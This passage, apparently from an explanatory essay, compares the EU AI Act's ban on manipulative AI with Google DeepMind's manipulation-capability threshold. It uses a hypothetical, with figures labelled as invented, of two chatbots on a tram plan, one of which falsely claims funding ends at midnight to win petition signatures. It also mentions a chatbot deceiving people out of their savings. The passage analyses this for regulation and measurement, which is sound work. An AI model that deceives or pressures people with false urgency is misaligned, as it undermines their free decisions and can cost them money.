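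The EU prohibition applies to systems that companies sell or use, and significant harm to one person may be enough to violate it. Google DeepMind's threshold applies to models capable of harm on a much larger scale. A chatbot that deceived a few hundred people out of their savings could therefore violate Article 5(1)(a) while falling far short of Google DeepMind's threshold. A model could also reach that threshold in testing before anyone had used it to manipulate members of the public.

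Several developers also discuss manipulation or related ideas in documents about their models. Akbulut and colleagues cite examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A document that specifies how a model should behave can work as a rule about methods. For example, a developer can check whether a reply contains a false deadline without knowing whether the user believed it. Such a rule complements a capability threshold, since a model that can manipulate people very effectively may still rarely do so in ordinary use.

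### Two systems with the same effect

Suppose researchers test two chatbots on residents of Rosa's town, who rate the tram plan from 0 to 100. One chatbot gives accurate evidence about costs and passenger numbers. The other falsely says the government will withdraw the tram's funding at midnight unless enough residents sign a petition. Each talks to 1,000 people, and another 1,000 talk to neither. The numbers below are invented.

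| Measure | Accurate evidence | False urgency | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support before | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average support after | 55 | 55 | 43 |
| Effect compared with no chatbot | 12 points | 12 points | – |
| People who sign the petition | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 0% | 60% | – |

On an end-state test, average support would be 55 for both chatbots. Compared with the group that had no chatbot, both have an efficacy of 12 points of support and 10 percentage points more signatures. Only the count of cues differs between them, but that count would be the same even if the false deadline had persuaded nobody.

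Under Article 5(1)(a), the chatbot that gives accurate evidence uses no prohibited technique. The other chatbot uses deception, and the extra signatures suggest that it caused some people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. But signing a petition for a tram is unlikely to cause significant harm, so the prohibition would probably not apply. It might apply if that chatbot used the same false deadline to get people to put their savings into a worthless tram bond.

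Neither chatbot would come close to Google DeepMind's threshold, because a 12-point change in opinion about a local tram would not lead to severe harm. If both were far more persuasive and the subject were a national election, their effects would still be equal. The company would then have to decide whether an exceptional ability to persuade people with accurate evidence counts as a manipulative capability.

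The table also doesn't show that the false deadline caused the second chatbot's effect, since its other replies may have contained good arguments. The researchers could rerun the test without the deadline. If the effect fell from 12 points to 3, the deadline would account for most of it. If the effect stayed at 12, the deadline would have made no difference to average support, but the chatbot would still have lied to the people in the first test.
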